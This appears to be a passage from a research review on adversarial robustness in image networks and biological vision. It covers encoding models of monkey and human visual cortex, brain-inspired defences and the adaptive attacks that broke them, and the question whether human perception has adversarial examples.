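In Gaziv's experiments the model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, found that two models can predict neurons' responses equally well and still differ greatly in how well they control those neurons. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version, fitting both to the responses of face-patch neurons to 800 photographs. Both models predicted responses to new photographs with similar accuracy.

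The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from images that should suppress a neuron to images that should excite it. The average correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the ordinary one in one monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in a second. The adversarially trained model changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on textures such as hair and fur. When the researchers made images for which the two models predicted opposite responses, only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' firing.

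Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a similar pattern across five monkeys, ten networks and three visual areas. Most networks predicted neural responses about equally well, and the adversarially trained ones gave the most consistent control over those responses.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how this can happen. Natural images vary a lot in some features, such as broad shapes, and very little in others, such as certain fine textures. A model can give a fine texture far too much weight without harming its predictions for natural images, because the texture hardly changes from one natural image to the next, whereas an algorithm that designs an image can change it freely.

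An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a neuron's response equals a shape feature *A*, but a faulty model predicts *A* + 3*B*, where *B* is a texture feature. In natural images, *A* and *B* vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The model's typical error on these images is only 0.3, and its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the neuron's responses. However, the change of length 1 that most increases the model's prediction raises *A* by 0.32 and *B* by 0.95. The predicted response rises by 3.16, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.32. With a correct model, the whole change would go into *A*, and the neuron's response would rise by 1.

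The example also explains why, as the group also found, some models that control neurons badly can still predict which of another model's images will work. If the correct model raises *A* by 1 and leaves *B* alone, the faulty model predicts the response exactly.

The theory deliberately simplifies by treating the neuron and the model as linear. It still gives a plausible reason why adversarially trained networks have an advantage, which is that they rely less on faint patterns. It also means that accurate predictions for natural photographs are weak evidence that a model uses the same features as the brain.

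### Models fitted to human brain scans

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in people's brains, so most models of human visual cortex are fitted to fMRI scans. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* examined such models, built on 14 standard networks and some adversarially trained ones. The models predicted activity in three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. The standard models were similarly accurate, but perturbations too faint for people to notice changed their predictions drastically. In one case, a perturbation pushed the predicted response to a face outside the region's expected range. Random noise of the same size had little effect.

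A perturbation designed on one standard model had little effect on the others' predictions, so the models had reached similar predictions by relying on different patterns. Perturbations designed on adversarially trained models transferred better. They had to be larger to change those models' predictions substantially, and they altered recognisable content. For example, perturbations that raised the predicted activity of the face region made an image look more like a face.

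The study concludes that the adversarially trained models are closer to the brain, partly on the assumption that imperceptible changes leave the brain's responses stable. It included no new brain recordings to test this, and Guo's results show that the assumption can fail for small groups of neurons. But each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons, and their combined response may be more stable. Even Guo's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, so the standard models are probably too fragile.

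Researchers have also used a model to choose sentences and tested them on new people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people while they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. The team used the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL to predict the average response of the language network, a set of regions in the left half of the brain that are active when people understand or produce language. Predictions for sentences left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses, out of a maximum of 0.56 set by noise in the scans.

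The researchers then searched about 1.8 million existing sentences for 250 that should produce the strongest response and 250 that should produce the weakest. The first set included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the second included "We were sitting on the couch". In three new people, responses were 85.7% stronger to the first set than to ordinary sentences, and 97.5% weaker to the second. Another four people read the sentences in blocks that each contained only one kind, and their responses were 12.9% stronger and 56.6% weaker. The size of the effect evidently depends on the design of the experiment, and both experiments had few participants.

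Surprising or badly formed sentences tended to produce stronger responses. Controlling brain activity in this way is not deception, since a reader may correctly understand both the sentences that produce strong responses and those that produce weak ones. The researchers also chose whole sentences instead of making small changes to one, so the experiment does not measure robustness.

In another test with two people, Tuckute and colleagues used gradients to rewrite random sentences. The sentences meant to raise the brain's response did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed. Many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words, which were not in the data the researchers had used to fit the model to the scans.

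## From 2019: networks built or trained to resemble the brain

Besides fitting encoding models, researchers have used neural recordings or general knowledge of biological vision to change networks, hoping to make them harder to fool.

### Training on brain activity

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, began with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 grey photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. For each pair of photographs they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to do two things at once: classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures, and respond to pairs of photographs as similarly or differently as the mouse brain did. Training minimised the loss

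*L* = *L*(task) + *α* × *L*(similarity),

where *L*(task) is the usual classification loss and *α* sets the weight of the brain data. For each pair of photographs,

*L*(similarity) = [arctanh(*S*(network)) − arctanh(*S*(brain))]²,

where each *S* is the similarity of the responses to the two pictures. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 costs about 50 times as much as one between 0.10 and 0.15. If the similarity is 0.5 in the brain and 0.8 in the network, the penalty is (1.10 − 0.55)², or about 0.30.

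Neurons' responses are noisy, so Li and colleagues used a model's predictions of those responses instead of the raw recordings, which did not give the same benefit. With the predictions, the network classified about 50% of pictures correctly under the heaviest random noise, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network.

The gain against attacks was much smaller. For each of 1,000 pictures, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would cause an error. The table shows the median size of these changes, measured by the largest change to any pixel value and converted into brightness steps.

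| Training | Median smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 steps |
| With similarities from another image network | 0.71 steps |
| With shuffled brain data | 0.77 steps |
| With brain data | 0.87 steps |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 steps |

Shuffling assigned the similarities to the wrong pairs of pictures but still produced more than half of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a second task of any kind, and the information from the mouse brain added only about a tenth of a step. Li and colleagues replied that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against kinds of change it was not designed for, whereas their method helped on several measures. They suggested combining the two.

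Some of what the network learned from the mouse data may also be available from the images alone. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities predicted from mouse cortex and those from a simple comparison of pixels, and proposed using the pixel-based similarities instead.

Later stages of the visual system should be more useful, because their responses depend more on what an object is. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested this with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. They trained seven networks to classify images while matching the activity of one brain region each, from the primary visual cortex to an area near the front of the object-recognition pathway. Networks matched to later regions were generally more robust, and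 the order of the regions also held under several other attacks. Four comparison networks, including two trained on shuffled brain data, were about equally vulnerable. The shuffled data are a more convincing control than the one in the mouse experiment, because they brought no comparable benefit.

In 2023 Joel Dapello and colleagues used recordings from the IT cortex of six macaques to make a late layer of artificial networks more like IT cortex, while keeping the networks able to recognise objects. The networks that best matched the responses of animals left out of the training also tended to resist attacks better and make mistakes more like people's. These benefits did not extend to object categories missing from the recordings, so a network for general use would need recordings of responses to a far wider range of objects.

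It is not clear which property of the brain's responses makes networks more robust, but it may be the level of detail they lead a network to rely on. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance in the networks trained on human scans. Networks that relied more on a middle band of detail, which people also need to recognise objects, were more robust, with a correlation of 0.98. They then trained new networks to rely on that band by scrambling the rest of the image. These networks were no more robust, and some were less robust, so the correlation was not evidence that the middle band caused the robustness. Training networks to rely on coarse detail made them slightly more robust, but it changed their reliance on detail much more than the brain data had.

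### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of standard networks with a model of the primate primary visual cortex and trained only the later layers. The model applies filters that respond to edges of various sizes and angles, with settings based on measurements of real neurons. It then adds random noise to each output, whose variance equals that output, because a neuron's firing varies in roughly this way.

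The researchers tested the design on ImageNet with several kinds of small perturbation, including changes of up to one brightness step per pixel value.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack | Blur, noise and other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With simulated cortex | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The simulated cortex did almost as well as adversarial training under attack and lost less accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks were very weak. The test allowed changes of at most one step, while the adversarially trained network had been trained to resist changes of four. The simulated cortex protects against tiny perturbations with little computation, though these results do not show that it could replace adversarial training against larger ones.

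Most of the network's resistance to attack depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points, to about 20%. Adding noise to the first stage of an ordinary network produced less than half of the full design's improvement on attacked and damaged images, so the filters mattered too.

Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it and a single calculation may point in a poor direction. Dapello and colleagues tried to prevent this by averaging ten gradients at every step of the attack. They also turned the noise off after training, and more than half of the gain in robustness remained. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers rely on more robust features. These are good reasons to think part of the improvement is real, though a more thorough attack might still have reduced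 it.

Other teams have simulated earlier stages of vision. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) put a model of the retina and the relay to the cortex in front of a network, which improved its performance on damaged images by 12.3% relative to the standard version. Adding the simulated cortex raised the gain to 18.5%. The images had ordinary kinds of damage, not changes optimised to cause errors.

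### Blurred edges and repeated processing

Standard networks lack foveation, the concentration of sharp vision in a small central region of the retina called the fovea. Researchers can imitate it with blur, as in Elsayed's simulated retina, or by replacing the outer parts of an image with scrambled patterns that keep the local texture. In *Foveation*, Pramod and Deza (2026) discuss several possible reasons for foveation. The best known is that uniformly sharp vision would need far more nerve cells. They also discuss, as an open question, whether seeing objects at many levels of sharpness teaches the brain more robust features.

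Experiments have given mixed results. Manish Reddy Vuyyuru and colleagues reported in 2020 that sampling images unevenly, as the retina does, made networks more robust to small perturbations. A year later, Jonathan Gant and colleagues added scrambled peripheral vision to a network and found a significant gain for recognising scenes but not objects. Blurring the edges of an image leaves its centre sharp, so an attacker who knows where that centre is can still put fine patterns there.

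Evidence that the brain uses recurrent processing to recognise objects is stronger. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues collected photographs that monkeys and people recognised but standard networks did not, along with photographs that all three recognised. They recorded from monkeys' IT cortex and measured when its activity was sufficient to identify the object. This happened about 30 milliseconds later for the photographs the networks had failed on. A single pass through the visual system would not explain the delay well, so Kar and colleagues attributed it to recurrent processing. Very deep networks predicted the later activity better than shallower ones did, which suggests that additional layers can partly substitute for recurrent processing.

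Nobody had altered those difficult photographs to exploit a weakness. Recurrence protects a network from an attacker only if it still works when the attacker takes it into account. An attacker can write out a recurrent network as a longer non-recurrent one, with the same weights repeated at each time step, and compute the gradient through all of it. Dapello's team attacked CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Without the simulated cortex in front, its accuracy fell nearly to chance, like that of the two non-recurrent networks in the test.

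Other defences repeat a calculation to clean up an image or correct the network's internal activity before it produces an output. In 2022 Francesco Croce and colleagues adapted their attacks to a range of these defences and found that none was significantly more robust than a good network without the extra processing, and some made the network less robust. Repeated processing may still help with difficult ordinary images, and longer reasoning has made some language models more robust, but the 2022 tests give little reason to expect repeated processing alone to stop an attacker who adapts to it.

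Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina, which smooth out differences between the cells. The resulting filter can be written as a recurrent network. With this filter and training on noisy images, a ResNet-50 network was 75.7% accurate under an attack that took one gradient step and 83.1% accurate under one that took many. The second attack should do more damage, so the higher score suggests that it was not working properly and that the test may overstate the network's robustness. Yue and colleagues also report that the advantage disappeared when they let the training gradient pass through the filter. They suggest that the brain may benefit from having no feedback from the cortex to the retina. A simpler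 possibility is that the filter mainly hides the information an attacker needs.

### Growing up with poor eyesight

Babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. Image networks usually train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. In one version, each pass through the photographs represented two months of life. Early passes used blurred, nearly grey images with the weakest patterns removed, and later passes gradually restored what was missing. The researchers tested every network on sharp images.

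The schedule made networks rely much more on shape. On pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture, an ordinary network chose the shape in 34% of the answers that matched either object. The balanced version of the schedule raised this to 83%, and a stronger version to 90%, compared with about 96% for adults. The improvement in contrast contributed most. When the researchers presented the same stages in random order, the network relied less on shape, so the order mattered as well as the variety of images.

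Accuracy under a multi-step attack rose from 11% to 39%. However, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of a brightness step. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight brightness steps, about 31 times as large. Saving the perturbed picture as an ordinary image file would remove the perturbation, because each value would be rounded to the nearest whole step.

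Lu and colleagues also compared their schedule with adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks resisted the gradient attacks well, but training with the schedule took less than a quarter of the computing time and gave better results on most kinds of blur, noise and bad weather. It also gave better results on what the researchers call black-box attacks, but these added random noise and did not use the network's outputs to search for weaknesses. The schedule is therefore promising for training networks to handle poor viewing conditions, but its value against a determined attacker is largely untested. The experiment with the shuffled order measured only reliance on shape.

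### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported much larger gains, and at the standard budget. They started from the fact that human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements, even when someone is looking at one point, and larger movements that bring different parts of a scene into the sharp centre of vision. The brain therefore receives many slightly different images of each object, and they suspected that this makes vision more robust.

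Their network received four copies of each picture at once, made at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and then scaled to the same size. The program randomly shifted each copy, added noise, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. The researchers also trained each of several intermediate layers to give its own answer, because when an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still contain evidence of a dog.

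They combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. Suppose one layer gives "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 3, a second gives them 4 and 2, and an attack has pushed a third layer's scores to 1 and 20. The average scores are 3.3 for "dog" and 8.3 for "car", so the attack would succeed if the scores were simply averaged. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores, which gives 0 and −2 for the first two layers and −19 and 0 for the third. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each category, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes the middle score for each category, 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer is "dog". The version for intermediate layers uses a score near the top instead of the middle one.

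Fort and Lakshminarayanan used no adversarial training and reported accuracies under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. They used AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that RobustBench runs. When they changed an image until the network gave it a chosen label, the image also came to look like that object to people. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, so it seemed to confirm that the defence had made the network process images more as people do.

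Within months, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that most of the defence's robustness came from the difficulty of computing a useful gradient. They trained the defence with its published code, which gave somewhat lower scores than the original paper's larger models, and attacked 100 test pictures from each collection with a budget of eight steps throughout.

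| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, designed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further standard refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax's output depends on only some of the layers at a time, so a small improvement in the attack often leaves the final scores unchanged. The attackers made a copy of the defence that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, designed perturbations against the copy, and then used them on the real defence. They dealt with the noise by averaging the gradient over many random versions of a picture.

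A simple check could have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence's last layer to guarantee that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of them, so its failure to find adversarial examples for the real defence was weak evidence that none existed.

Fort found that the attackers' first report also had a bug, which allowed perturbations ten times the permitted size. The table gives the corrected results. The defence still scores far below even Madry's early adversarially trained network, which reached 44.0% on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported about 78% for a version with adversarial training, but the new attack did not test that version because they had not released it.

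Something similar had happened in 2017, when Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed a defence inspired by the way neurons process their inputs. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed within weeks that it had mainly caused numerical errors in the attacker's gradient. A resemblance to human vision can be a reason to try a defence, but it is not evidence that the defence works. A high score on a standard set of attacks is not evidence either if the defence contains randomness or unusual steps that those attacks were not designed for. The claim that a defence works becomes credible only after people who understand it have tried hard to defeat it and failed.

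### Whether likeness to human vision predicts robustness

Dapello's team built their simulated cortex after comparing 30 existing networks. Those that better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque primary visual cortex were also more accurate under very weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. But the simulated cortex predicted the neurons' average responses about equally well with and without its noise, while its robustness differed greatly, so predicting these responses well evidently does not ensure robustness.

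A larger comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, October 2025), found a much weaker relationship. It covered 144 networks and 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also measures their accuracy. The researchers attacked each network with AutoAttack. At a budget of a quarter of a brightness step, a network's average similarity to brain recordings explained 9.4% of the variation in robustness, and its average similarity to human behaviour explained 5.7%. At one full step, the figures were 2.9% and zero.

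Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks with a simulated visual cortex because AutoAttack could not compute reliable gradients for them. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated how robust such networks are. This suspicion is reasonable, but the failure of an automatic tool does not show how the networks would do against an attack adapted to their noise.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest budget, the brain test that best predicted robustness was similarity to neurons in area V2 that respond to natural textures. Networks that classified objects by shape were also more robust. Similarity to human fMRI scans tended to go with lower robustness, although training on such scans had made Shao's networks more robust. The two results are compatible, because an existing network can match the scans for reasons unrelated to what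 it would learn from training on them.

The most robust networks had similar scores across the Brain-Score tests, while the vulnerable ones varied widely. Hoak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that particular kinds of likeness to the brain produce robustness. However, their collection included adversarially trained networks, and this training may produce both robustness and a particular pattern of scores. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) supports this possibility. It compared versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that adversarially trained versions corresponded better to human fMRI responses, even though they had not been trained to resemble the brain.

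A network that is more like human vision is also not always more robust. In Lu's experiments, an adversarially trained network resisted gradient attacks better than networks trained on blurred images, even though it relied on shape less than they did and much less than people do.

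## From 2019: whether brains lack adversarial examples or resist known attacks

Several defences for neural networks seemed strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Nobody can yet design such an attack for a human brain, so there are two possible explanations for why adversarially altered photographs rarely fool people. The absence hypothesis is that small changes to ordinary pictures don't cause serious errors in human vision, and that even an attacker with a complete description of someone's brain would find none that did. The access hypothesis is that such changes exist but attackers lack the means to find them.

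The two hypotheses predict different results as models of the brain improve. If the absence hypothesis is right, attacks designed with better models will soon stop improving, and the changes that work will be large enough to alter what the picture shows. If the access hypothesis is right, the change needed to fool people will keep shrinking, and an attack designed for one person will affect that person more than others.

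The small bias that Veerabadran's group found with faint perturbations fits either hypothesis. Because of this bias, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) fears, in a talk about the experiments titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, that video, sound and text generated for one person from their online history could control them far more strongly than the perturbations did. But a bias of two or three percentage points in a forced choice is weak evidence that such control is possible.

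### The argument from geometry

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that if a classifier sometimes misreads noisy pictures, it probably has errors close to the clean ones too. Suppose that random noise changes every value in a picture by a typical amount σ, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. The typical size of that part is σ, however many pixels there are. If the classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy pictures, the nearest error lies at

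distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33.

With noise of 0.1 per value, or about 25 brightness steps, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. Typical noise in a picture with 150,528 values has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, roughly 170 times that distance. An attacker who spread the 0.23 evenly would change each value by only 0.15 of a brightness step.

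A much lower error rate barely increases the distance to an error. At one error in a million, the distance is 0.48. For someone who judged a noisy picture every second for 80 years and made a single mistake, it would be about 0.6.

The networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction. In one case, noise of 0.08 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

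Human vision may not meet the assumptions; for example, the boundary need not be flat. Imagine a viewer who recognises the panda until the total length of the noise exceeds 38.96. Random noise with so many values nearly always has a length just below that limit, so this viewer misreads only about 1% of the noisy pictures. A typical noisy picture is only 0.16 from an error, but the clean photograph is almost 39 away. People would resemble this viewer if they failed only when there was too much noise overall.

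Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. It guarantees that at least half of the *noisy* pictures lie within the calculated distance of an error, and this is true of the imaginary viewer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for the clean picture, which is the one an attacker starts from.

The argument also assumes that a person's answer depends only on the picture, but people also make mistakes because they blink, lose concentration or press the wrong button. If someone errs at random on 1% of trials, there may be no picture that they reliably misread, so their error rate doesn't show how far a given picture is from one they would misread.

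A learner can also avoid nearby errors by finding the right rule. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network trained on a million points to tell two spheres apart, one inside the other. It made no mistakes on 10 million test points, but parts of its boundary were in the wrong place, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres. A person would soon notice that every point was exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre, and could then classify them all correctly. People probably do not recognise dogs by such a simple rule, however.

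### How large a robust model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If *n* examples have *d* dimensions each and their labels are partly random, a model with *p* parameters that fits some of that randomness must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

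√(*n* × *d* / *p*).

Fitting the labels takes about *n* parameters, but keeping the constant near 1 takes about *n* × *d*. They guessed that ImageNet photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixel values suggests, and estimated that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They called this comparison highly speculative. The largest of the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues targeted in 2026 has just under 200 million parameters.

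A similarly crude estimate suggests that the brain is large enough for a smooth fit. Someone who takes in three views a second for 16 hours a day sees about 1.3 billion views in 20 years. If each view has an effective dimension of 1,000, a smooth fit needs about 1.3 trillion parameters, and the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. This removes one objection to the absence hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the brain's responses are smooth, because a large model can still be fragile, as the attacks on DINOv2 showed.

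The requirement also does not apply to a model that does not fit the random part of the labels. The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function gives nearly the same value for most inputs. Mathematicians are still extending the result to other kinds of data, in papers such as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026).

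### What an attacker lacks

The access hypothesis is based on the practical advantages that attacking a network has over attacking a person. A better brain model would give someone attacking a person only some of these advantages.

| Advantage against a network | Difficulty with a person | What a good brain model would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | Nobody can take a gradient through a living brain | An approximate gradient |
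| Repeatable trials | The same picture produces varying responses | The average response |
| Millions of queries | A million pictures at one a second take 35 eight-hour days | Unlimited simulated answers |
| A fixed target | People learn, adapt and get tired | A copy that needs regular refitting |
| Control of the exact input | The eyes move several times a second | Nothing without an eye tracker |

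Models of individual brains are still fairly inaccurate. The model in *TRIBE* (2025) predicts fMRI responses to films. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.54 with individual participants' responses, where 1 is the highest value that the noise in the scans allows. This is about 29% of the explainable variance, rather than the 54% given in the paper, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

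The next version, TRIBE v2, draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) report in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* that the model predicted a new group's average response better than most members' own scans did. In the clearest data, its correlation with the average was about 0.4, twice that of a typical member. Further training on at most an hour of one person's scans made it two to four times as accurate for that person as a simple linear model. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data.

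Such a model would be more useful for finding weaknesses that people share than those of one individual. It is also coarse, predicting responses at about 20,000 points on a cortex with some 16 billion neurons. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that TRIBE v2 works from visual features averaged across the picture, which may discard information about where things are. An attacker needs that information to decide how to change each pixel.

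Recordings from single neurons give more detail, but researchers can rarely make them in people. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of mouse visual cortex that adapts to new mice with little extra training. Even accurate predictions would not guarantee a useful gradient. Prince and colleagues found that two models that predicted the activity of monkey neurons equally well differed greatly in how well they controlled those neurons.

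*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) notes that no model can predict responses perfectly if they vary for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, as people's responses may. An attacker doesn't need perfect predictions, though, because a perturbation can work on average without working every time.

Eye movements are a more serious obstacle. If the model that Gaziv and colleagues used is right, each glance needs its own perturbation, so the attacker would have to track the viewer's gaze. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) shows that brain models can already use each participant's gaze, though predicting a response from recorded gaze is easier than altering the picture fast enough to keep up with eye movements.

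### Attacks on a model of the fly

Researchers have come closest to a white-box attack on an animal's vision with fruit flies, because the connections between the flies' neurons have been mapped. A model called flyvis copies these connections and learns its remaining 734 parameters by training on a motion task. Two teams attacked the model in 2026, but neither tested living flies.

Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, simulated objects on a collision course and optimised their surface texture until a decoder reading the fly model's activity predicted a miss. The textures reversed the delayed correlation between brightness at neighbouring points, which the model's motion detectors rely on. The same reversal occurs in the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern that swaps light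 and dark between frames seems to move backwards to flies, monkeys and people. Textures designed only to reverse this correlation, without using the model, still lowered the predicted probability of a collision to about 0.3.

This modestly supports the access hypothesis, because an attack on a model pointed to a weakness that real animals have. The model was also less robust to every adversarial attack than two similar networks without the detailed biological wiring. However, the model leaves out much of the fly's biology, and scientists had discovered reverse-phi decades earlier without any model.

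Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tried to reverse the direction of motion that the model detected in moving stripes. This usually took changes of 21% to 27% of the stripes' contrast. Random noise of the same size failed in all 660 attempts. But plain stripes moving the other way also worked, at about twice the size of those changes, so the attack seems to have relied largely on adding real motion in the opposite direction.

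### Whether strong attacks have to be meaningful

Dhawan's result fits the main counter-argument to the access hypothesis. Attacks on people must transfer from some other system, and patterns that influence very different visual systems are likely to be real features of objects. A strong attack on people may therefore change what the picture shows, as many of the attacks Gaziv's group designed in 2023 seem to have done. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives further examples, from attacks limited to changes of eight brightness steps. One altered picture of a house looked like a road to both the model and people, and one of a sea looked like a mountain. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

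Readers debated the same point in the comments on Richard Ngo's short story "Trojan Sky". In the story, patterns in the night sky take over the mind of anyone who watches them for long enough, and the victims infect others through gestures and sounds. One reader thought a sufficiently powerful intelligence could find such patterns. The reader argued that the eyes send the brain roughly eight million bits a second, that advertising already steers people to some extent, and that the brain is flexible enough to carry out many kinds of instructions.

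A sceptic replied that a pattern exploiting quirks of the brain would probably affect people differently, and might fail if the viewer's angle or mood changed. The sceptic also argued that what people see influences their actions mainly through how it looks to them, and that this appearance contains far less information than the eyes take in. Even if such patterns existed, they might not produce any behaviour the attacker wanted.

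The first reader pointed out that attacks that work on many AI systems tend to look more reasonable to people, and offered cults as a human example. The sceptic thought the point about AI systems supported the other side, because an attack that works on very different minds must exploit something they share and not a hidden quirk in one of them. The sceptic added that cults control much of what their members see and hear for long periods and respond to their behaviour.

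Another reader suggested that the patterns in the sky worked badly because their makers got little feedback on their attacks. Ngo answered that the makers could have created people to experiment on, and that the main difficulty was overwriting a mind with a brief image. On that view, full access would not be enough to take over a mind.

The sceptic's case against a takeover is strong. Attacks on image classifiers make them choose a wrong answer from an existing list, and do not install new behaviour. The number of bits entering the eye is only an upper limit on an attacker's influence. But the argument about meaning applies only to attacks that transfer from models to people. Researchers have never attacked a person directly, so their experiments would not have revealed attacks that exploit one person's quirks.

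Reznik's networks agreed with people far less often on images designed to fool those networks than on images designed to fool other networks. Experiments have only tested people on images designed to fool other systems, so they could miss much of human vulnerability. Reznik and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte with suggesting in 2015 that each person may have hidden vulnerabilities of their own. The fly models are consistent with this, since Dhawan found that the smallest successful attacks on one model worked on only 15% of the others, although all had the same wiring.

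### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

Guo and colleagues, whose attacks on monkey neurons grew stronger as they refitted their model, suggested a similar experiment on human perception. Researchers would fit a network to one person's answers, use it to design perturbations within a fixed budget, test them on that person and refit the network. The access hypothesis predicts that the effect would keep growing over many rounds, while the absence hypothesis predicts that it would level off. With 10,000 two-way choices, chance would typically move a person's score by half a percentage point, so a two-point bias would be detectable. The choices would take less than six hours at two seconds each.

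Other people should also see the altered pictures and describe them in their own words, with no time limit. If they too see a cat in the altered dog, the attack has probably turned it into a picture of a cat. If only the targeted person sees a cat, we can call that a mistake by comparison with everyone else's answers. That would be the clearest evidence yet of a human adversarial example. *NeuroVolve* (2025) is a first step toward such tests. It evolves images toward chosen responses in a separate model of each of eight people's brains, but it generates whole images, and the test would need small changes to existing ones.

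An experiment with monkeys could test whether the brain corrects disturbed signals. Researchers could train a monkey to report the object in an image, then record its neurons while it viewed images like those that Gaziv's group used to shift neural responses in IT cortex. If the responses shifted as intended and the monkey still answered correctly, later processing or the many unaffected neurons would be protecting its perception. If its answers changed too, the small perturbations would be affecting what it perceives.

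A test in flies would cost less, and Garcia-Duran and colleagues propose using models like theirs to generate stimuli for animal experiments. Researchers could compare how often flies jump away from an approaching object when it has an optimised texture and when it has a random texture of equal contrast.

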